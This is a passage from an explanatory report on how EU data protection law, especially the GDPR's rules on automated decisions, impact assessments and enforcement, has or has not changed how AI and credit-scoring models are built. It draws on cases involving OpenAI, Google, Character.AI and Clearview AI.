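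There is little evidence of change beyond SCHUFA. Many European lenders use simple models, but they did so before the GDPR. Credit scoring with logistic regression is decades old, and the banking supervisors who approve the models banks use to calculate their capital expect bank staff to understand them. Regulators have come closest to asking for simpler models in non-binding guidance published in 2020 by the UK's data protection authority and the Alan Turing Institute. It advises organisations to use interpretable models where they can, and opaque ones only after weighing the risks.

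Companies have instead bought or built tools that explain complicated models after training. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 81% of the UK financial firms that used AI also used at least one explanation method. The most common were feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%), which both estimate how much each input contributes to a model's output.

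In the bank's simple score, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by how far the applicant's figure is from the average. Suppose the average applicant earns €40,000 and has 0.5 missed payments, and so scores 8 − 1.5 = 6.5. The refused applicant scored 3, which is 3.5 lower. Her income accounts for 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 of the difference, and her missed payment for −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5. For a neural network, a program has to estimate these contributions by running the model many times with different inputs.

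A bank could put these numbers in a letter, but they are more useful to its own engineers. If the customer's account number contributed −2, they would know that something had gone wrong in the data. In 2020 Umang Bhatt and colleagues published interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. They found that the users of explanation tools were mostly machine learning engineers debugging their models, and seldom the people those models affected. Veale and colleagues had likewise noticed two years earlier that most explanation software served the person using a system, not the person being judged. The interviews are a small sample from before both rulings, so practice may have changed since. But they are evidence against crediting the GDPR with the popularity of these tools, since engineers would want to debug their models under any law, and some engineers in another set of interviews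 had not heard of the debate.

The 2024 survey suggests another reason why the law has had little effect on models. Firms described only 2% of their AI uses as fully automated. Some of the other uses did not involve decisions about individuals, but Article 22 does not apply wherever a person has a real part in the decision. The right to an explanation that the Court found in Article 15 is also tied to automated decisions. A lender can avoid both by giving a loan officer a real part in its decisions, which costs less than replacing a model.

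### The proposed change to Article 22

The Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would rewrite Article 22. The current text gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission's version would allow controllers to take such decisions, but only in those three cases. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. The permitted cases are the same in both versions, so this part of the change is mostly one of emphasis, although it could influence a judge in a doubtful case.

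The change to the contract exception has more practical effect. Regulators currently read "necessary" strictly, so a bank that receives 200 loan applications a month could not easily argue that it needs a computer to decide them, because its staff could. A bank that receives 50,000 has a better argument. Under the Commission's text, both banks could automate these decisions even if a human could make them.

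In March 2026 the member states seemed likely to drop the amendment. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The Council presidency's draft of 21 May restores the opening reference to a right not to be subject to automated decisions, and keeps human intervention and the right to contest. But its recital still says that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also take. Where several automated methods would work equally well, the controller should use the least intrusive one, which could in principle affect its choice of model.

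Another amendment in the package may matter more for explanations, because the Court based the right to an explanation on Article 15. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse access requests under that article if they were made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. A bank could have tried to refuse an applicant who wanted its reasons in order to get a loan. The May draft limits such refusals to cases where the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as a request made only to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation.

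Like the other GDPR amendments, these changes now await the Parliament's position. The United Kingdom has already gone further than either EU text. According to Rijo, British law has generally allowed significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards, and has kept the stricter rule only for special categories of data. Lenders in London and Frankfurt worked under almost identical rules for years but now work under different ones, so researchers could compare them to see whether the stricter rule leads lenders to build simpler models or only to hire more loan officers.

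## Impact assessments and compliance on paper

By the time a bank explains a refusal, it has already built the model behind it. Article 35 of the GDPR applies much earlier, requiring a controller to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before starting any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Designs are easiest to change at that stage, so this duty ought to have influenced models more than any other.

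### What Article 35 requires

The article lists three kinds of processing that always need an assessment: automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions about them, large-scale use of special categories of data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The bank's credit model is the first kind. Training a language model on web text is not on the list. But regulators have published nine signs of high risk, including new technology, very large datasets and data combined from different sources. They generally expect an assessment if two are present.

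An impact assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, analyse the risks to people and set out measures to address those risks. The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice if it has one. The officer is an employee or outside adviser who monitors compliance and does not take orders on how to do so. The controller must also seek the views of the people affected, but only "where appropriate".

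The controller is legally responsible for the assessment, but who writes it varies widely. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 professionals in 17 countries who write, review or advise on assessments. Some thought the data protection officer should do the assessment, while others thought the officer should only review it. Often one employee from the business fills in the form alone, and sometimes a lawyer without technical knowledge writes it. The finished document goes to the officer or a manager for approval, and many organisations also send it to the project team.

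The public rarely sees a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR does not require publication, though regulators recommend publishing at least a summary. Of the 21 interviewees who discussed publication, ten said that organisations keep their assessments internal, and five said that they publish them.

A regulator normally sees an assessment only if it asks for it or if the controller finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, in which case Article 36 obliges the controller to consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator has up to eight weeks to reply and can add another six, so a controller has a reason to conclude that the remaining risk is not high. Suppose the bank, like some of the interviewees, scores each risk by multiplying likelihood by severity, each from 1 to 5, and counts 15 or more as high. It rates unfair refusals 4 on both scales, for a score of 16. If its staff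 decide that a yearly bias check lowers the likelihood to 3, the score falls to 12 and the bank can start at once. If they think the check makes no difference, the bank may have to wait 14 weeks. The GDPR does not fix the scale, the threshold or how much a yearly check should lower the score.

### An assessment of Microsoft's Copilot

One of the fullest published assessments of an AI system comes from its customers. In December 2024 SURF, which buys software for Dutch universities and colleges, published an assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot by the consultancy Privacy Company. Copilot takes an employee's question, adds passages from emails and files the employee is allowed to open, and sends everything to a language model, which writes an answer.

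The opening entries, on how the data flow and for what purposes, changed nothing by themselves. But in writing them the assessors could not fully establish what Microsoft recorded about each person's use of the tool. They rated four risks as high, and SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being. The entries that led to a change, or proposed one, were these:

- **Data about users.** Microsoft did not make clear what it collected or how long it kept it. It later gave more information, which is a level 1 change.
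- **Access requests.** People who asked Microsoft for their data received incomplete answers. Better answers are a level 2 change.
- **False statements about people.** Copilot can get facts about a colleague wrong. The remedies were mainly warnings and instructions for users, at levels 1 and 2.
- **Web search.** Administrators can switch off Copilot's access to the web, which is a level 2 change.

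In September 2025 SURF reported that there were no longer any high risks, but two medium risks remained, concerning false statements and how long Microsoft kept usage data. SURF now advised using the service with caution instead of not using it. The assessment therefore delayed adoption and got a very large supplier to improve its service, but SURF did not ask for a different language model. Its members were buying a finished product and had no say in its training.

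A developer's own assessment could go deeper. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from Catalonia, has entries on the lawfulness of training, minimisation and how long to keep data. When the bank fills in the minimisation entry, it might realise that it does not need applicants' postcodes and drop the column, a level 3 change. It is hard to find out whether AI developers make such changes, because private companies almost never publish their assessments.

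### What studies of assessments have found

The GDPR made a form of privacy impact assessment compulsory, a practice that was already common in English-speaking countries. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on how organisations use these assessments, including the GDPR's version. It covers 45 studies, selected from 746 records found in four databases. Twenty-eight used qualitative methods such as case studies and interviews, and only four used surveys. Many of the qualitative studies did not properly describe how the researchers collected or analysed their data. The review found little evidence that assessments achieve their aims.

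The studies most often mention benefits for legal compliance and communication with regulators. Some also describe developers who became more aware of privacy and found better ways to handle personal data. But practitioners said that organisations complete assessments as a routine and then put them "on a shelf", or begin them after the design is fixed and most of the money is spent. Consultants' income also depends on the organisations they assess. One account describes tension over the final wording of reports because clients wanted to hide the main problems from potential critics.

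Most of those studies use data from before the GDPR or from a single sector, so the interviews that Wairimu and colleagues conducted between February and April 2025 are more useful here. Twelve of the 26 interviewees had no explicit criterion for a good assessment. Eleven said that organisations rarely or never consult the people whose data they use. Several said that assessments are usually an afterthought, and six said that nobody reviews them once they are finished. One privacy engineer pointed out that a privacy team can hardly know whether the answers in a form are accurate without testing the system, and that few teams have people who can do that.

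Some interviewees were less critical. A privacy adviser in the UK said that if a whole project turned out to be high risk, the team would stop it. A head of privacy and AI governance in Poland said the same about activities that are too risky. These two accounts are the best evidence in the study that an assessment can change a decision, but neither includes an example. The interview guide also included a question about whether an assessment had led to changes in the system. The published results don't include a count of the answers, which would be the most important figure.

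The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, and they are not a representative sample of the profession. Because the interviewees earn their living from assessments, one would expect them to exaggerate the benefits, so their complaints are more credible than their praise.

European regulators are trying to make assessments more uniform. They promised standard templates in a July 2025 statement, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, and the EDPB published one for impact assessments in 2026. A template can ensure that a controller fills in every entry but, as one interviewee said, not that the entries are right.

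### Google and PaLM 2

On 12 September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether Google had been required to carry out an impact assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, a large language model, and whether it had done so. The commission described the inquiry as part of a wider effort by European authorities to regulate the development of AI models (Data Protection Commission, 2024). Google said it took its duties seriously and would work constructively with the regulator, Newsday reported.

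Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023 and had already moved its products to the newer Gemini models when the inquiry opened, as Fortune (2024) noted. An assessment can therefore no longer influence the design of PaLM 2, whatever the regulator decides. The decision could still set a precedent on whether developers must assess the training of a general-purpose model separately from the products they later build on it.

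The regulator had announced no decision in the PaLM 2 inquiry by early December 2026, more than two years after the inquiry began. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the large cross-border inquiries that ended or reached a key stage that year. The list omits the PaLM 2 inquiry but includes the one into X's training of Grok, which opened seven months later. The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026) covers an investigation into Google's use of location data that began in 2020. At that pace, the PaLM 2 inquiry would end in 2030 or 2031.

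The same regulator got a much quicker result with Google's chatbot Bard in 2023. A missing assessment can delay a product's launch, but after launch it leads only to an investigation.

This may be why the Irish regulator also works with companies informally. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary form of supervision that allows it to "influence product design at the pre-processing stage". In an entry for an international award, the Data Protection Commission (2025) counted 97 recommendations to companies including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, and wrote that numerous companies had made improvements. The regulator had reason to present its work well in that entry, and the one example with any detail is modest. After the regulator raised concerns about a chatbot at Etsy, an online marketplace, the company added a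 link to its help centre and a mention of retention periods to its privacy policy, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. These are changes at levels 1 and 2. Companies may have made larger changes in private, but outsiders cannot confirm them.

### Character.AI's late assessment

Character.AI lets users, including minors, create virtual characters and chat with them. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation into its American operator, Character Technologies, in November 2024 and fined the company €158,000 on 3 July 2026. The news agency Radiocor reported that the company had been late to draw up its impact assessment and to appoint a representative in the EU. The authority also found fault with the company's privacy information, safeguards for minors and age checks.

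Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000 and ordered compliance measures* reports breaches of Article 35, on impact assessments, and of the articles on transparency and default settings, but not of Article 6, on the legal ground for processing. Breaches of the transparency rules alone carry a maximum fine of at least €20 million, so the €158,000 fine was less than 1% of the legal maximum. The authority also ordered corrective measures. New notices and age checks would be changes at levels 1 and 2, and none of the reported violations points to a change in the language model.

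Britain's regulator dealt with a similar problem without a fine. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, because it thought Snap had not properly assessed the risks that its chatbot, My AI, posed to teenagers in particular. Snap kept the chatbot available throughout the case and wrote a more thorough assessment. In May 2024 the regulator closed the case, satisfied with the new assessment and Snap's safeguards.

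### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the main theory of how a law can produce documents and offices without serving its aim. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not specify what an employer had to do to comply. In a 1992 study of 346 organisations, Edelman showed how employers responded by creating anti-discrimination offices and written rules. These measures let an employer show respect for the law, whether or not they changed who got hired.

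Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases and reported in 2011 that judges had increasingly accepted employers' compliance structures as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether they worked. In effect, employers had helped to decide what the law required of them. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to control.

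Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied the theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws also contain vague duties, such as data protection by design. Waldman argued that compliance staff, consultants and software vendors turn these duties into forms, audits and records, which companies then present as compliance. The GDPR is especially open to this because it requires controllers to demonstrate compliance, which is easiest to do with documents.

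An office can signal compliance and also do its job, and Edelman did not claim that every such structure is a sham or that the people who run it act in bad faith. This report uses "symbolic compliance" to mean a structure that signals compliance but does not serve the aim. From outside, it can look the same as several other situations. Suppose the bank's credit model refuses too many people from one district because the postcode acts as a stand-in for ethnic origin.

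- **Open breach.** The bank writes no assessment. A regulator can establish this by asking for one.
- **Symbolic compliance.** The bank writes an assessment after the launch, rates the risk of discrimination as low without testing for it, and files the document.
- **Honest work that fails.** The bank tests the model before launch, finds the gap and removes the postcode. The model picks up the same pattern from the shops where applicants use their cards, and the refusals continue.
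- **Evidence for a regulator.** The bank finds the gap and keeps the postcode, and its managers sign a statement that they accept the risk. The model stays as it is, but an authority that obtains the statement can prove that they knew.

Compliance documents can be useful even when they change nothing at first. In February 2026 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, inspected an Amazon warehouse at Passo Corese, near Rome, after media reports about the company's use of workers' data. It found that Amazon was using a software platform there that it had introduced after writing its impact assessment in April 2022, though the company could not say exactly when it had introduced the platform. Inspectors could tell from the assessment's date that the original version could not have covered the platform. The Garante has also used questions about documentation to investigate training. In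 May 2025 it asked the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot, about its risk assessment and how it had protected personal data while training the underlying language model (Garante, 2025).

### Consent banners

Researchers cannot easily measure symbolic compliance in impact assessments, because companies keep most of them private. Consent banners are easier to study because they are public and software can inspect thousands of them. A separate EU law requires websites to get consent for most tracking cookies, and the GDPR defines valid consent. Advertising companies use data from these cookies to target people and to train the models that choose advertisements.

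In a study published in 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues collected the consent banners that the five most popular suppliers of consent software provided to 680 of the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK. They checked three minimum conditions: visitors had to consent by a clear action, rejecting had to be as easy as accepting, and the site could not tick optional boxes in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no button to reject everything, and only 12.6% had one that took no more clicks than the button to accept.

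The researchers also ran an experiment with 40 participants, in which removing the reject button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sites had therefore displayed a request for consent, but in a form that made refusal less likely. The experiment was small, but the direction of the effect is not surprising.

In 2024 Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues at ETH Zurich published an automated analysis of 97,000 websites popular in the EU, which tested what happened after visitors refused cookies. Of the sites that offered a way to reject cookies, 65.4% probably collected users' data after a refusal. The researchers used a machine learning model to guess each cookie's purpose, so some of these cases will be errors. They also studied a different set of sites from the earlier study, so the two figures do not show a trend. But the result is closer to what Edelman described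 than a misleading button is, because the reject button exists but often doesn't fully work.

Cookie banners also changed quickly once an authority demanded something specific. In January 2022 the French regulator announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them, and gave them three months to fix it. That April Google introduced a button to reject all cookies in Europe. The change was at level 2, and the order that led to it concerned a feature anyone could check by visiting the site.

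### The case for privacy officers and procedures

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan give a more hopeful account of compliance staff in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), based on interviews with privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. They found the strongest practice in the United States and Germany, where senior officers took part in business decisions and tried to anticipate objections from customers and regulators. In Spain, detailed legal formalities took up much of the officers' attention. On this view, vague law can be useful because a company that cannot simply complete a checklist has to employ someone with judgement.

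Bamberger and Mulligan had earlier compared two American border projects that planned to use radio chips, which strangers might be able to read from a distance. The same law required a privacy assessment of each. The State Department's assessment of its electronic passport was perfunctory, whereas the Department of Homeland Security took the assessment of its border entry system much more seriously. Bamberger and Mulligan credited the difference to Homeland Security's privacy officer, who had expertise, staff and standing within the department. The evidence is thin, since their later work on Homeland Security drew on interviews with four people, but the comparison is good because both departments had the same legal duty.

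Other research in Edelman's field suggests the same. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They found that diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while making particular people or committees responsible for results increased it the most. If this holds for privacy, a named officer who must answer for a project should matter more than a better form.

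Waldman replies that Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy officers, who described what they wanted their companies to do. When he interviewed engineers and designers, many told him that the privacy team had little part in their work. Some engineers' accounts of writing compliance reports are similarly discouraging. Both sides can be right, because a privacy officer may influence which projects a company approves without influencing how engineers build them. A bank, for example, might sometimes decide not to launch a credit model, but otherwise launch the model its engineers would have built anyway.

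### A test for telling theatre from effect

An outsider with access to a company's files could check whether an impact assessment changed anything, though not whether the company was sincere. The test is to take one risk from the assessment and compare the design before and after someone recorded that risk. The assessment had an effect if the design changed after the risk was recorded and the company had no other reason to change it. A decision to stop or delay the project also counts as a change.

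A single assessment may change nothing because the design was already good, but a long series without changes is stronger evidence of a problem. Suppose a working procedure would change one project in ten. The chance that it changes none of five projects is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so five assessments without a change prove little. The chance that it changes none of 30 is 0.9³⁰, about 4%, so a company whose last 30 assessments changed no designs probably has a procedure that does not work.

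The test can understate or overstate an assessment's effect. Engineers who know that the privacy officer will reject a plan may never propose it, in which case the test would miss even a strong effect. A company could also cheat by proposing to keep data for ten years so that the assessment can "reduce" this to the two years the company wanted all along. Emails and drafts from before the privacy team got involved would help expose this.

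| Assessment | Written in time? | Change that followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF's assessment of Copilot | Yes, for members that had not yet adopted it | Advice to wait, and better information from Microsoft | Effect at levels 1 and 2 |
| Projects that two interviewees would stop | Yes, by their account | The project ends | Effect, if the accounts are accurate |
| Assessments that one consultant described as set aside and forgotten | Not known | None | Theatre |
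| Character.AI | No | None reported from the assessment itself | Breach, and too late to shape the launch |
| Amazon's assessment of April 2022 | Before the platform existed | None reported | Evidence for inspectors |
| Google's PaLM 2 | Not known | Not known | Undecided |

None of these assessments demonstrably changed a model's training data, objective or weights. The clearest effect came from a large group of customers who could refuse to buy from Microsoft. Their assessors had bargaining power that a company's own privacy officer may lack, and they published the result, so Microsoft could not ignore it without others noticing.

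The same test would work for the safety frameworks that AI developers now publish, if outsiders could see the designs and decisions that came before each document. Data protection authorities can already get the equivalent records for impact assessments, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets them order a controller to hand over any information they need for their work. The Irish regulator could ask a developer for its last 30 assessments and the design drafts that preceded them, and count the changes.

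## Enforcement against AI developers

An authority that obtains such records can also act on them under Article 58 by reprimanding a controller, ordering it to change how it processes data, restricting or banning the processing, or ordering it to erase data. It can add a fine to any of these measures. An order affects how a company builds a model more directly than a fine does, because the authority can specify in the order the change it wants.

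### The lead-authority system

Suppose a user in Lyon complains about a chatbot whose developer has its main EU establishment in Dublin. The French authority passes the complaint to the Irish one, which investigates as lead authority and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, who have four weeks to object. If the Irish authority does not accept their objections, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop because the company deals with one regulator instead of dozens.

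A developer with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can investigate and fine it separately. OpenAI was in that position when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Even when a developer has a lead authority, other national authorities can take urgent measures in their own countries for up to three months.

Authorities opened 414 cross-border cases in 2025 and reached 572 final decisions through the one-stop shop, according to the EDPB. The EDPB did not have to settle a dispute in 2024 or 2025. McCann FitzGerald reports that the EDPB sees this as progress towards consensus, but it could also mean that authorities decided fewer of the cases they disagree on.

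Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads most of the cases against them. In 2023 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objected that 83% of the cross-border complaints the authority received ended in an "amicable resolution", according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association*.

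### How many fines there are, and how many companies pay

*Numbers and Figures* (2026), by the law firm CMS, counts 2,685 published fines up to 1 March 2026, worth about €6.11 billion. Ireland imposed nine of the ten largest. Two later fines, €825 million for Uber and the €403 million for Google covered in Euronews' *Irlanda, Big Tech* (2026), would bring the total above €7.3 billion. The true number of fines is higher because some authorities publish only the larger ones. Authorities issued 2,161 in 2025 alone, according to GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*.

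Companies have paid little of the money they were fined. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed just over €4 billion in fines by April 2026 and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to its *Fines* page. A single Meta fine accounts for €17 million of that €20 million. Irish fines become payable only when a court confirms them, and an appeal blocks collection until it ends. The Irish fines under appeal total about €4.02 billion, roughly two thirds of the value of all fines CMS has recorded in Europe.

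Companies also challenge the EDPB itself. It was a party to 15 cases before the EU courts in 2025, according to the EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026). TikTok, Meta and Meta's subsidiary WhatsApp had brought ten of them, and the Irish authority three.

noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) used data protection authorities' own statistics to calculate that 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The share was 6.84% in Slovakia, 0.26% in Ireland and 0.03% in the Netherlands. noyb files many complaints with these authorities and wants more fines. Its figure also understates what complaints achieve, because someone who complains about an unanswered request for their data may get the data without the company being fined. Still, the figure shows that a company under investigation will probably not be fined.

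Nobody publishes a count of the fines that concern machine learning. CMS sorts fines by business sector and by the rule the company broke, and its only example of a fine involving AI is a €5 million fine in Italy. None of the ten largest fines it lists was for training a model, and neither was the later fine against Uber, although some of the fines against Meta and LinkedIn concerned advertising systems that rely on machine learning.

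### Why a 4% maximum can cost little

Take a developer with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion. Its maximum fine is 4% of that, or €40 million. If its chance of receiving such a fine is 1%, the expected cost is

0.01 × €40 million = €0.4 million.

Suppose a developer would have to spend €2 million to remove personal details from its training data. A manager who cared only about expected fines would leave them in unless the chance of the maximum fine, €40 million, exceeded 5%. Even this calculation overstates the deterrent, since authorities rarely impose the maximum. With CMS's average fine of about €2.3 million, a 1% chance of being fined gives an expected cost of only €23,000.

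The 1% is an assumption, and it is much too low for some companies. noyb's 1.3% is the share of cases that end in a fine, and most companies never face a case. But several authorities can investigate a famous chatbot within weeks.

The calculation also counts only the fine. If the developer earns 30% of its turnover in the EU, a year-long ban on its product there would cost it €300 million in sales. At the same 1% chance, that is an expected loss of €3 million in sales, more than seven times the expected fine. In Italy's case against OpenAI, the suspension had far more effect than the fine. A developer may also have to pay lawyers and compensate the people affected, and some customers will not buy from a supplier under investigation. Fines against one company can influence others too. In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said a fine against their own company would push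 its managers towards compliance, and 61.5% said fines against other organisations had an influence. The survey recorded opinions and did not observe what managers did.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a software error let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about it in the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI gave people no proper notice, had no legal ground for training on their data, produced false statements about them and did not check users' ages.

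OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend its order on nine conditions, which the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists together with OpenAI's replies. OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the seven that were due that month, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* mentions a more visible privacy policy and a new form that let people in the EU keep their data out of training. Sorted by the four levels, OpenAI's changes look like this:

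| Level | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 1. Documents | A notice about training, links to it at sign-up, a new legal ground, newspaper advertisements |
| 2. Data handling and features | Forms for objections and deletion requests, a question about age, a plan for age checks by the outside company Yoti |
| 3. Training data and method | Leaving out the conversations of users who opted out |
| 4. Type, objective or weights | Nothing |

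The evidence that the order caused the level 1 and 2 changes is unusually good, because the Garante named most of them and OpenAI made them within 17 days. The level 3 change applies only to people who use the form and only to later training.

The Garante had objected that OpenAI had no legal ground for training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. The models did not change because the Garante asked OpenAI to change the legal ground, not to retrain or alter them. It told OpenAI to stop relying on its contract with users and to choose between consent and legitimate interest, and OpenAI chose legitimate interest. The Garante also wanted a tool for correcting false statements about people, or for deleting their data if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction and that people could send requests by email or through the form.

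In May 2023 OpenAI also told the Garante that it limited personal data in training by leaving out websites with large amounts of it, collecting nothing from the dark web, and using a Microsoft tool to remove personal details during fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to its use. These are level 3 measures, but OpenAI described them as its practice and did not link them to the order. It attached an impact assessment dated 19 May, the same day as its letter. The first draft of the assessment dated from 24 February, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch.

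OpenAI and the Garante fell out over the ninth condition, a public information campaign. OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers and pointed to an interview with one of its executives, and the Garante objected that it had not agreed to any of this. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It had found five breaches:

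- OpenAI did not report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante.
- It had not identified a legal ground before it began training on personal data.
- Its privacy information was inadequate.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It did not carry out the campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.

OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. It appealed, and in March 2025 a court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

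### Why the fine fell

On appeal, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judge accepted OpenAI's objection about jurisdiction and did not examine its other nine, including the one about the legal ground for training. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully.

The outcome of the case depended on the order of events. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023. The Garante formally opened proceedings to fine the company on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EU, which made Ireland the lead authority. The Garante issued its fine almost nine months later.

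The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were over before 15 February 2024, and it sent Ireland only its files on continuing breaches. The judge rejected this. She relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company acquires an EU establishment before the final decision. The opinion concerns "mainly" continuing breaches, which in her view does not exclude finished ones. She added that an authority would otherwise have to classify the breach before anyone knew whether it had the power to decide the case. Other national authorities had already passed their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

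Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, object that the judge never showed how Ireland could punish conduct that had ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. There may now be no authority that can punish it. They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek had an EU establishment recognised a month before an authority fined it, that fine and all other pending fines would fall.

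The objection is strong for a breach with a clear end, such as the failure to report the March 2023 incident within the GDPR's 72-hour limit. It is weaker for training, which OpenAI has continued since 2024 and the Irish authority can therefore still investigate. The judgment comes from a single judge at first instance, and in June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

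### Is it true that there was one fine and no survivors?

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the judgment, sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". It describes the ChatGPT fine as the only final decision in Europe covering the period when companies launched generative AI to the public.

That is true of ChatGPT but not of generative AI as a whole. The American company Luka develops Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million, the same amount as the Italian fine that CMS mentions. It found that, as of 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal ground for the service and lacked an adequate privacy policy and a working age check. These breaches date from within months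 of ChatGPT's launch. No court is known to have annulled the fine.

In July 2026 the Garante fined Character.AI's developer €158,000. Italy has now fined at least three developers of generative chatbots, and about €5.2 million of the €20.2 million in fines still stands. Neither remaining fine was for how a company trained its model, and the only fine that dealt with training is no longer in force. The Garante has not announced a result from its separate inquiry into the training of Replika's model. The claim is therefore wrong about the number of fines but right about training.

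Fines are also a poor measure of what authorities have achieved. Ireland's Data Protection Commission obtained pauses from Meta and X without fining them, and a more recent case that directly concerns training also involved no fine. On 4 December 2026, the Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that people's AI agents could read. An agent connected to someone's email also has access to messages from her friends, who never agreed to this and probably do not know. The companies have promised not to train on private communications, and several also made commitments about sensitive data such as health records.

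If the companies keep their word, this is a level 3 change that excludes data they wanted to use, which makes it better evidence of an effect on training than the filters developers use to improve quality. But this evidence rests on the regulator's own account. The regulator does not name the companies in its statement or explain how anyone will check their training data, and only promises to ensure that they keep their commitments.

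### Clearview AI and the limits of an order

Authorities had much less success with Clearview AI, an American company that copies photos of faces from the web and sells a search service to police forces. The Dutch authority put Clearview's collection at more than 30 billion photos. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and two photos of the same person produce similar lists. When an officer uploads a picture, the program finds the most similar lists and shows where the matching photos came from.

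Clearview has no establishment in the EU, so national authorities acted separately. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. All four found that it had no legal ground for its database. Italy, Greece and France also ordered it to delete the data of people in their countries. France set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, and in 2023 it demanded €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it had complied.

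Clearview maintains that it has no place of business or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. It did not formally object to the Dutch fine, so it lost the right to appeal. However, it has no known European assets that an authority could seize. In October 2025 noyb wrote that Clearview had ignored the EU authorities' decisions and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. The Dutch authority had already said it was investigating whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

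Clearview did appeal in the United Kingdom, where the regulator had fined it £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that data protection law did not apply because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement. In October 2025 a higher tribunal largely sided with the regulator and sent the case back.

Deletion would also be difficult for a company willing to comply. To remove everyone in France, Clearview would have to know which of its faces belong to people there, and most photos do not show this. Even if it succeeded, it would have deleted photos and lists of numbers, which is a level 2 change, and the network that converts faces into numbers would work as before.

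Authorities have had more success against Clearview's users. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used the service without permission. In the United States, where courts can enforce orders against Clearview, the company settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private companies nationwide.

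### American orders to destroy models

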